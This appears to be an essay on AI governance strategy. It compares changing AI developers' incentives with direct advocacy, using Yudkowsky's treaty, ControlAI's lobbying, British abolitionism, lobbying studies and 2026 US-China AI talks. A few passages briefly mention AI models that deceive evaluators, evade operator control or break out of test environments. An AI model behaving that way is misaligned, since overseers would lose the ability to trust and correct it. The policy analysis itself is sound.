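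Critics of a leaked draft of a federal AI bill, which Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, objected that it would override much of state law on AI safety while making it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In a response that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the company wanted only narrow limits on state law and would revise the wording. He defended the approach as a way to win over members of Congress who would not support a bill without such limits. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states should be free to exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. The criticism may have moved Anthropic towards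 a stricter position, or at least a clearer one.

Karpf also objects that the evaluators lack the government backing of bank supervisors, Amodei's model for them. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that force, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing, since the engineers beside them earn far more than they do. Anthropic's plan for nonprofit evaluators to use their own funding removes one source of dependence, and METR's right to publish removes another. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and a company is most likely to want to do that when the evaluators have found something serious.

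## The case for direct advocacy

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI put little hope in arrangements that a company can end at any time. They would rather tell governments and voters exactly what they fear and ask them to forbid it.

### A law that applies everywhere

The best known of these advocates is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) starts from his premise that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to control one and we might not get a second chance if the first attempt failed. On that premise, people far from the company that built it would be in as much danger as those nearby.

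On this premise, closing one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly cooler, but shutting down 5 percent of AI research doesn't save 5 percent of the victims, because everyone still dies a little later. One person's change of heart achieves just as little. Yudkowsky expects that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the company would replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research themselves, the researchers would move to other firms and Nvidia would sell its chips to somebody else.

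Yudkowsky wants a treaty that halts the growth of AI capabilities and confines specialised AI chips to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the other countries would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He wants them to say this plainly in advance, so that the force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

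Yudkowsky's call for a treaty is direct advocacy for changing incentives. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he thinks that removing one person leaves the pressure on everyone else in place. The treaty would take away the option of racing from all the companies at once. He also thinks smaller changes are nearly useless, and most people who study incentives disagree with him on that.

That conclusion depends on how much a delay is worth. Yudkowsky grants that a partial shutdown would buy a little time, and in Gan's model, a few months of safety research make a race more survivable. If a year's delay cut the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 45 percent, a law that achieved only that delay would be among the most valuable ever passed. If the chance stayed at 99 percent either way, the delay would be worth only the extra year. Small measures can also become parts of a larger law. Yudkowsky says he told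 supporters of a national ban on new data centres that an AI built abroad would be just as deadly. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

Yudkowsky's precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite their hostility, because the leaders of both expected to suffer in a nuclear war. It slowed the spread far more than many people in the 1940s had thought possible without a world dictatorship. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky argues that a single country that allowed superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so his treaty would have to work better than nuclear nonproliferation has. It would help that AI development currently needs large, visible facilities, which is one of the conditions under which Sandberg finds that bans can succeed.

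### Telling politicians the real reason

Some people who fear extinction prefer to talk to politicians about job losses, AI-assisted bioterrorism or data centres' water use, because they expect politicians to be more receptive. Soares gives four reasons against this in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a supplement to a book written with Yudkowsky.

First, campaigning on a lesser issue to disguise concern about a larger one is dishonest, and people notice. Someone who privately considers an issue secondary will tend to argue for it in ways that don't quite make sense, and listeners will conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. Second, the disguise is probably unnecessary. Soares describes dinners at which people "concerned about AI" raised the danger of terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about AI that improves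 itself and wipes out humanity, perhaps within three years. Third, remedies for the smaller problems don't solve the larger one. A law against deepfakes, for example, doesn't change the race to superintelligence. Finally, there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

The evidence that candour works better is mostly anecdotal, and officials who accept such invitations are probably more receptive than their colleagues. The charge of dishonesty also applies only to people who hide their main concern. A campaigner who truly fears engineered diseases can say so without misleading anyone. Soares accepts that pointing out where the issues overlap can win support.

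*The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (Alfour, 2026) discusses the Direct Institutional Plan, which Alfour devised for ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators on the danger of extinction. The plan assumes that a legislator must first pay attention, then learn the facts, then come to care, and then act. Many policy organisations treat getting legislators to care as the obstacle, so they work hard to sound respectable. Alfour thinks this is the easiest step, because people already care about staying alive. Most of the legislators ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction.

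In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British legislators, and 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates, one on the risk of extinction and one on a possible international moratorium. One reader replied that only 35 of the supporters sat in the House of Commons, about 5 percent of its members, and that 33 had recently signed an unrelated motion on chatbots. In their statement, the supporters call on the government to deliver the binding regulation of powerful AI that it had already promised, which is much less than a ban.

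Alfour replies that the essay was making the narrower point that experts were wrong when they warned ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction. The figures support that point fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence that a legislator who signs a statement will later vote for a law that costs a large industry money.

The pattern extends beyond Britain. *Best practices already exist*, a post also published as *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, reports that 39 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. They included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. The post also credits one ControlAI employee with prompting parliamentary hearings in Canada. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but a count of public statements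 is easy to check.

### From agreement to votes

In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) objects to Yudkowsky's essay, arguing that informed and sympathetic politicians may still do nothing. Most Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still prohibits it. More Americans have supported than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, and it continues. The government did not ban the most common form of asbestos until 2024, decades after scientists had established that it causes cancer. Kuperman concludes that Congress will not reliably pass even a popular law unless its members fear losing their seats over it.

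The same gap may explain why public concern about superintelligence has produced so little law. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. However, the institute had a position on the question, and few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when they give up nothing by waiting. The survey also did not show how many respondents would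 change their vote over the issue.

A small group whose votes depend on one issue can outweigh a much larger group that mildly disagrees, as happened with the Cuban embargo. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed the embargo as one of 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying in Washington. American farmers wanted to sell food to Cuba and had allies in Congress from farming states. But many Cuban-Americans in Florida cared intensely about the embargo, and Florida could decide a presidential election. The farmers' bill failed in one Congress after another.

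Kuperman therefore wants to replace politicians as well as persuade them, and promotes a presidential campaign by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work. One reader objected that a slim chance of electing a sympathetic president might be worth less than a moderate chance of persuading whoever wins. Kuperman replied that the two plans are compatible, because other candidates will take the issue seriously only once they see that voters do.

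Yudkowsky wants to change AI companies' options by treaty, Alfour wants to change what legislators know, and Kuperman wants to change what legislators must do to keep their jobs. None of them relies on the companies' goodwill. They disagree with one another, and with the people who design fines and tariffs, about which actor to start with, but all three agree that somebody has to ask openly for the outcome and give the real reason.

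### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) studied what they consider the most expensive case in modern history of a government making a sacrifice because it was convinced that doing so was right. A sceptic might reply that governments rarely make large sacrifices for this reason.

In the years before 1807, British ships carried about half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the British slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's colonies. Britain also worked until 1867 to end other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all this cost 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and about 5,000 British lives, mostly from disease. By comparison,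 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in foreign aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

Most of the cost was lost business rather than direct spending. The navy, diplomacy and courts cost 0.05 percent of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 percent. The two largest items, each over half a percent, were lost business with slave traders and lost exports to the British West Indies. Those two figures depend on a judgement about how trade would have developed without abolition, so the total is much less certain than the direct spending.

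Britain was in the position of the only firm that shows restraint in the basic game. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape report that scholars now reject the older argument that British slavery was already in economic decline, which would have made abolition cheap.

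#### Why Britain paid

Most Britons had thought slavery wrong long before they did anything about it. Protestant Dissenters supplied the energy and money for the campaign to end it. They belonged to churches such as the Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, and faced legal disadvantages for staying outside the Church of England. They believed that God punishes nations as well as individuals, and many saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established church. They were trying to save England as well as the enslaved. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for distant strangers would have been enough.

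The abolitionists never had a majority in Parliament. Before 1807, they had about thirty committed supporters in the House of Commons. They organised petitions instead, which gathered about 390,000 signatures in 1791–92 and nearly 1.5 million in 1833, almost twice the number of eligible voters. In 1807, conservative politicians found abolition easier to concede than electoral reform, which would have threatened their own power. After the electorate expanded in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, while the two main parties were usually 4 to 16 percentage points apart. When a Whig government tried in 1841 to end the duties that kept out cheaper, slave-grown sugar, 33 of its own MPs deserted it and it fell.

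Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes, each supporting the other's cause. The abolitionists agreed on little except slavery, so they could not offer support on other issues in return, and the parties gained only the popularity that came with the cause. Voters put their convictions ahead of their material interests, paying more for sugar and losing trade. Their votes then gave politicians who cared less about abolition an interest in supporting it.

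Some politicians may have needed no such incentive. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on parliamentary votes over whether to end the navy's expensive anti-slavery patrols. They found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols. But ideology and electoral interest are hard to separate, because voters who hate slavery tend to elect people who hate it too.

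#### What worked abroad

Persuasion did much less outside Britain. The abolitionists had expected other countries to follow Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade. Several governments agreed in principle to stop trading in slaves, but they resisted letting the British navy search their ships, and slave traders evaded the patrols by changing flags. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade.

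Britain used bribes, diplomatic pressure and force to get other states to end the slave trade. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 percent of the reduction in the trade to direct British efforts. Moral advocacy persuaded Britain, which then changed the incentives of other states.

This one case was chosen because it was extreme, so it can't show how often conviction prevails, and Kaufmann and Pape think such cases are very rare. But it suggests that fear and political organization help. The Dissenters feared for their own country, much as Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to fear for their own families. They also had congregations, 1,300 local anti-slavery societies by 1831, and enough votes to bring down a government. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence do not yet have comparable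 organization or votes.

### How often lobbying changes policy

Baumgartner and colleagues studied a broader sample. They chose active lobbying organisations at random from official records, to avoid studying only famous successes, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

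| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy stayed the same on about 60 percent of the issues, even though more of the competing sides wanted change than opposed it. This is only a rough guide to a moral campaign's odds, because the sample covers issues as varied as trade with China and payments for social workers.

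When policy did change, the change was usually large, which gives some support to advocates who ask for everything they want. But the researchers did not test whether bold requests succeed more often than modest ones, and on some issues, such as permanent trade relations with China, Congress never seriously considered a compromise.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure in lobbying. The side with more of a given resource won 45 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the measure. One reason is that lobbying coalitions often mix rich and poor groups, so most contests were fairly even. But where defenders of existing policy had a much larger share of the resources, they won six times out of seven.

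Advocates of AI regulation could easily be outmatched. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI in 2023 as civil society did. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a campaign can face the effects of money its opponents spent years ago. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) says that a small top tier of interest groups affects which policies governments adopt, even if total spending on the two sides cancels out.

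The president's position predicted the result much better. Significant change followed within four years on 8 of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for change, and on 3 of the 18 where it actively defended existing policy. Presidents may choose issues on which they expect to succeed, so their support may not have caused all of this difference. Still, persuading one president could be worth more than persuading many legislators.

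Change also took a long time. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it, so it lasted at least six years. British abolitionists needed about twenty years to end Britain's slave trade. Such delays are a problem for advocates who believe that superintelligence may be a few years away, though incentive measures such as taxes and tariffs have to pass the same legislatures.

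### When a fine weakens a motive

Crowding out gives people who favour advocacy another reason to distrust incentives. If a payment or penalty weakens people's moral or civic motives enough, it may reduce good behaviour.

The best-known study, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), examined ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the economists only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

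| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. The usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues summarise in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. The 10-shekel fine was not expensive, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no change in motives. Before the fine, parents may have worried that a centre would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late. The fine suggested that paying 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and parents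 still knew this after it ended.

The second study concerns civic duty. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported a 1993 survey of 305 Swiss residents whose community was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. When interviewers asked whether they would accept the store, 51 percent said yes. When the interviewers asked again, adding that parliament would compensate every resident, only 25 percent said yes. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, and raising them for those who had refused changed only one person's mind. Unlike the parents in Haifa, these residents were making a hypothetical choice and gave up no real money by refusing. But the same people gave both answers a few minutes apart, so the offer itself is the most likely cause of the fall.

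The basic game shows how crowding out could affect a company. In it, a firm earns 1 more by racing than by restraint. Suppose its director dislikes endangering people enough to count racing as a loss of 1.2, and so chooses restraint. A fine of 0.5 might make racing seem acceptable as long as the firm pays, and reduce that loss to 0.4. The fine and the remaining reluctance would total 0.9, less than the gain from racing, so the firm would race. A fine above 0.6 would still deter it, but if a later government repealed the fine and the director's earlier reluctance did not return, the firm would race.

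#### When incentives strengthen motives

A French city had fewer delays a year after it began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centres, the opposite of the result in Haifa. The city had included parents in the group that planned the scheme. It justified the fine by the trouble that delays caused staff, rather than by their cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and a centre could exclude a child as a last resort. The city introduced all these measures at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The threat of exclusion alone might explain the result, since it removed the reassurance that a small fine may have given parents in Haifa.

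Incentives can also support a motive by protecting people who act on it from careless rivals. In the experiment with student employers and employees, rewards and penalties increased effort beyond what goodwill had already produced. An incentive is therefore most likely to crowd out a motive when it is small, looks like a price, or suggests that the people receiving it care only about money. A penalty that clearly marks an act as wrong and applies to everyone is more likely to reinforce conscience.

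It is unclear how much any of this applies to companies. A firm whose shareholders demand profit may have little moral motive to lose. But AI companies depend on employees who say they care about safety, such as those who signed "Pacing the Frontier". If a company came to treat safety as an expense, those employees might find it harder to object.

### Incentives and free choice

Arranging people's incentives would be open to a moral objection even if it always worked. An argument gives people a reason they can examine and reject, but a fine changes what they do whether or not they accept the reason behind it, so it seems to treat them as things to steer. The political theorist Ruth Grant, in *Strings Attached* (2012), argues that incentives are a form of power and that agreeing to one does not settle whether it is fair. Grant would also ask whether the purpose is legitimate, whether people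 can really refuse, and what the incentive does to their character.

The usual reply is that an open incentive leaves people free to choose. A director who faces a published fine can read the law, dispute it, obey it, or pay and carry on. Persuasion can also bypass judgement, by frightening or misleading people. One critic accuses ControlAI of using cherry-picked statistics in an earlier campaign against deepfakes, but Alfour disputes this accusation. Soares's complaint about people who hide their real concern is also about persuasion. The openness of the influence seems to matter more than whether it is an argument or an incentive.

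This reply works better for some incentives than for others. A company can ignore a fine of 1 percent of its revenue, but a small country that depends on trade cannot realistically ignore a trade ban, and the threat of an airstrike is plainly coercive. When refusal is impossible in practice, whoever imposes the incentive has to justify coercion. The usual justification is that the prohibited act would harm others who have not agreed to it, which is a strong argument for technologies that could kill people on other continents. Yudkowsky accepts that the treaty would rest on force, but argues that force which follows public rules is very different from unpredictable violence.

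The objection is also weaker when the incentives target governments and large companies rather than individuals. A payment may exploit a person's desperation, whereas an AI company has lawyers, lobbyists and the power to leave a market.

Someone who obeys only because of a fine has no reason to be careful where the fine doesn't apply. Legislators can't foresee every way an AI system might cause harm, but a director who understands the danger may take precautions that no rule requires. An incentive may not give the director that understanding, and open argument is one of the few ways to create it.

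### What advocacy can cost

Open campaigns alert opponents. Baumgartner and colleagues found that when one side mobilised, the other often did too, which helps explain why the two sides' resources were usually similar. Kuperman notes that people who oppose AI regulation are already putting large sums into American elections. They might have done so anyway, but a public demand to ban a company's main product gives it a strong reason to fight.

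A cause can also become attached to one political camp. British abolitionists had welcomed the support of French reformers, and when the French Revolution turned violent, conservatives began to associate abolition with revolution. A 1792 pamphlet accused William Wilberforce, the movement's conservative leader in Parliament, of being a Jacobin. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the movement took more than ten years to recover. British help later embarrassed French abolitionists too, because many French people suspected Britain's motives. The 39 members of Congress are split almost evenly between the parties, which suggests that concern about superintelligence has not yet become partisan in the United States. A campaign that relied on one party, or looked like a foreign plan to hold back American companies, could change that.

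Alarming messages may also reach people who respond with violence. In 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Yudkowsky replies that advocates cannot let what a disturbed person might do stop them from discussing a danger to everyone. He adds that violence would not even achieve its aim, because AI development would continue without Altman and the public would turn against the cause.

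The last drawback is that advocates may win a promise and stop pushing. A promise made under moral pressure can lapse when the pressure eases or keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic's promise to pause did. France abolished slavery during its revolution and restored it in 1802. Even Britain's 1833 abolition law left the enslaved working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation, but the owners treated the apprentices no better than before. The government ended apprenticeship in 1838, after another national campaign of meetings and petitions.

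## Judging whether the situation can be changed, and choosing an approach

A moral appeal can succeed and still leave people's incentives much as they were, as the campaigners behind Britain's 1833 abolition law found. An attempt to change incentives can fail just as badly if no powerful actor has interests that favour the desired outcome, or if the actors find a way around the change. Six tests help to spot these problems before anyone spends years on the attempt. In these tests, a lever is something that a person trying to change incentives can use to alter an actor's payoffs, options or information.

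| Test | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| The good outcome lies near some powerful actor's interest | Those who would benefit have nothing to offer or withhold, and nobody powerful cares about them |
| Few actors are pivotal | Whenever one actor agrees to stop, another takes its place |
| The shaper holds a lever that the target cannot route around | Avoiding the lever costs the target less than complying |
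| The change is self-enforcing once the shaper stops | Actors who keep to it fall behind actors who don't |
| There is time | The danger will probably arrive before the lever takes effect |
| The direction of the effect can be predicted | Well-informed people disagree about whether the change would help or harm |

Failing one test badly can be enough to make a plan fail, so moderate confidence on every test can still mean low confidence in the plan as a whole. If a reformer is 80 percent sure that a plan passes each of the six tests, and the judgements are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is about 26 percent.

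### How far self-interest reaches

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how good the long-run future could be if nobody aimed at the overall good. They see some hope in the history of wealth. Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world richer, but people who wanted money for themselves and their families traded and cooperated, which made humanity vastly richer.

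MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the same process would deliver most of what matters. People who pursue their own good have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and may have reason to create beings who are useful to them but miserable, such as digital servants. Some things, perhaps including wild nature, may also be valuable without being good for anyone in particular.

Trade can achieve more if at least some people care about the overall good. Suppose most people want a world like today's without its worst faults, while a small minority wants the most total wellbeing possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. This works because the two groups want different things. Two groups that each want every galaxy, for incompatible purposes, have much less to gain from a bargain.

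Bargains also leave out anyone who can't take part in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that groups who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and building movements. Chickens can do none of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, but that servitude could still be bad.

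Beings such as digital workers do better if somebody with resources cares about them. Suppose treating digital workers well would cost their owners 2, and a concerned minority values the improvement at 5. The minority can pay the owners 3, and both sides gain. But the minority's concern also exposes it to extortion, because the owners could threaten to treat the workers worse unless it pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that threats, if people carry them out, could destroy much of the future's value even if they use only a small share of its resources.

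MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5 to 10 percent. This is a personal judgement about the very distant future, and it depends on the view that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. A reformer who wants to prevent a disaster has an easier task because, as *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) points out, most people care much more about avoiding a near-term catastrophe than about how well the long run goes, partly out of self-interest.

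Changing powerful actors' incentives is better suited to preventing harms they would share than to protecting those who have no power. When nobody powerful has a stake in the outcome, there is no existing interest for incentives to build on, so direct advocacy has to create one.

### Pivotal actors and levers

An actor is pivotal if its choice alone can change the result. If each pivotal actor has an independent 90 percent chance of complying, two will both comply 81 percent of the time, but twenty will all comply only 12 percent of the time. This calculation applies to dangers that a single defector can cause. When every participant's contribution helps a little, as with most pollution, a reformer can tolerate some refusals. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, could begin without most countries because the major producers had joined.

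Large numbers of actors are a problem for advocates too, since they would have to persuade each one separately. Advocates usually respond by appealing to one actor with authority over the rest, such as a legislature.

A penalty can't cost an actor more than the cheapest way of avoiding it. In the basic game, a fine of 5 for racing would make restraint the dominant strategy if firms couldn't avoid the fine. But if a firm can move its laboratory to a country without the fine at a cost of 0.5, the fine has the same effect as a fine of 0.5, and the firm still does better to race.

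China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, takes three conditions for economic pressure to work from the scholar William Norris. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does. The target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. The demand must be small enough for the target to accept, because no economic loss will move a government on an interest it regards as existential.

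By the essay's account, a decade of American tariffs and export controls aimed at China met none of these conditions. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as firms bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Japanese companies behaved similarly. From 2012 to 2022, 81 percent of Japanese multinationals in China took at least one step to reduce their exposure, but no more than 20 percent separated from the Chinese economy. The figures show that firms responded to the pressure by choosing the cheapest response, which was rarely the one governments wanted.

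### What keeps a change in place

A shaper may run out of money, lose an election or move on to another cause. The actors continue to compete, and their competition can gradually undo an arrangement even if nobody formally ends it.

The history of states illustrates how strong this pressure can be. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) explains why sovereign territorial states displaced other forms of political organisation in Europe, such as leagues of trading cities. Sovereign states did more to rationalise their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures, and were better able to wage war. These advantages helped them prevail without anyone planning that outcome.

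*Technological change and the international system* finds, from two hundred years of evidence, that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. The proposed explanation is that competition makes leaders fear attack or coercion if they fall behind. That fear gives them a continuing reason to break any rule that leaves its followers weaker than those who break it, but a rule that makes its followers stronger may spread without help, as standard weights and measures did.

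*War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* argues that competition produces larger but more decentralised empires where states interact sparsely, and larger, more centralised states where they interact densely. Competition therefore does not always favour the most centralised or ruthless states. Someone trying to change powerful actors' incentives may know that rivals will adapt but be unable to predict what they will become.

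An arrangement can also stop being self-enforcing because the condition it relied on disappears. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend on their citizens less and can more easily disregard them. If AI systems did most of the work and fighting, every state could become more like these governments, and citizens could lose influence without losing any legal rights. A reformer should therefore ask what an arrangement depends on and whether that will still exist in ten years.

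Small differences in the yearly risk of repeal compound over time. A law with a 2 percent chance of repeal each year has an 82 percent chance of lasting a decade, compared with 20 percent for a law with a 15 percent chance of repeal each year.

### Time and direction

Some ways of changing incentives work within weeks, but solar subsidies took many years to make solar panels competitive. If a danger has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any given year, a method that takes one year to work has an 80 percent chance of being ready in time, and one that takes four years has a 41 percent chance. Leverage can also disappear before the danger arrives, for example when a buyer finds another supplier.

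Advocates can also run out of time, and many of them need the same slow legislatures. They can sometimes act faster by winning over one person with the authority to make the change, but the decision is less durable if that person can reverse it the following month.

The hardest failures to foresee are those in which a change does affect incentives, but in the wrong direction. Carbon credits led Russian factories to make more waste gas, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, better detection can delay restraint between rivals who half trust each other. If a change would do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, a reformer who is 60 percent sure it will help should expect a gain of only 2 units. This is a strong reason to start with a small trial that can be stopped, if the trial is large enough to show the effect and there is time to learn from it.

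### The United States and China in late 2026

Restraint between the United States and China on advanced AI is a difficult case for all six tests, and the answers depend on the degree of restraint. A slowdown like the one Amodei proposed in September would require far more from both governments than an emergency hotline.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's essay. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that President Xi said the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. Altman answered Trump's refusal by appealing to his self-interest, pointing out that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

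The two governments had nonetheless already agreed, at a summit in Beijing in May, to launch a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol, in particular to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the talks produced a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session of the dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

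By 26 September the US and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Washington said the dialogue would cover the development of AI and its possible dangers and benefits, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

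#### What each side would do anyway

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes a policy that relies on self-interest alone, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because it believes its security requires this, whatever the other does. The two would share information about new threats and about ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as evading a human operator's control. Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus and thinks agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now.

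Sharing safety methods with a rival can make sense even if they help it a little in the race. Sheehan's example is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use. The exchange would not require trust, because although American officials could not take a Chinese assurance at face value, they could often tell from conversation whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. Without such contact, each side will tend to assume that the other is neglecting safety altogether, and that assumption starts a perceptual dilemma.

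China has started to act on some of these risks for its own reasons. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes a new Chinese safety framework covering models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, and they don't give outside evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory.

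The companies' record is also mixed. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (Korea Times, 2026) cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows Chinese AI safety. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced systems rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

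Self-interest can also lead two countries to do much less than both need. Suppose a safety measure costs the country that adopts it $4 billion and prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, which would fall equally on the two countries. Each country will adopt it alone, because it spends $4 billion to save itself $5 billion. If the measure costs $6 billion, neither will adopt it alone, although if both did, each would spend $6 billion to save $10 billion. Sheehan's policy covers the first kind of measure, which Oye would call a case of harmony. The second kind is a prisoner's dilemma, and slowing down in a close race is probably an example. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

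#### Who would have to agree

Few actors are pivotal at present. *The Window Before the Workarounds* estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the most advanced models and the computing power behind them, and that most have close ties to the state. By contrast, the American trade measures of 2019 involved about 50,000 exporters. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress at the frontier, so the number whose agreement matters most may be even smaller.

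Each time a company releases a capable open-weight model, an agreement between two governments can address less of the problem. Anyone can download the model and run it privately, and neither government can recall it. A rule on how people use last year's best systems would have to reach millions of users, rather than just the few companies that train the largest systems.

#### Chips as a lever

America's main way to influence Chinese AI is to control exports of advanced chips. Sheehan describes Chinese researchers as working with far less computing power because of these controls. But a country with fewer chips may want to race just as much as before, so the controls can slow a rival without giving it a reason to hold back.

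The controls don't satisfy Norris's conditions either. *The Window Before the Workarounds* reports that the American chipmakers Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all made more revenue in China than in the United States. China can also retaliate. It supplies about 70 percent of the world's rare earth minerals and imposed export controls on them in 2025. And the demand was too large, because Beijing saw accepting the controls as accepting permanent American dominance in a technology that its security depends on.

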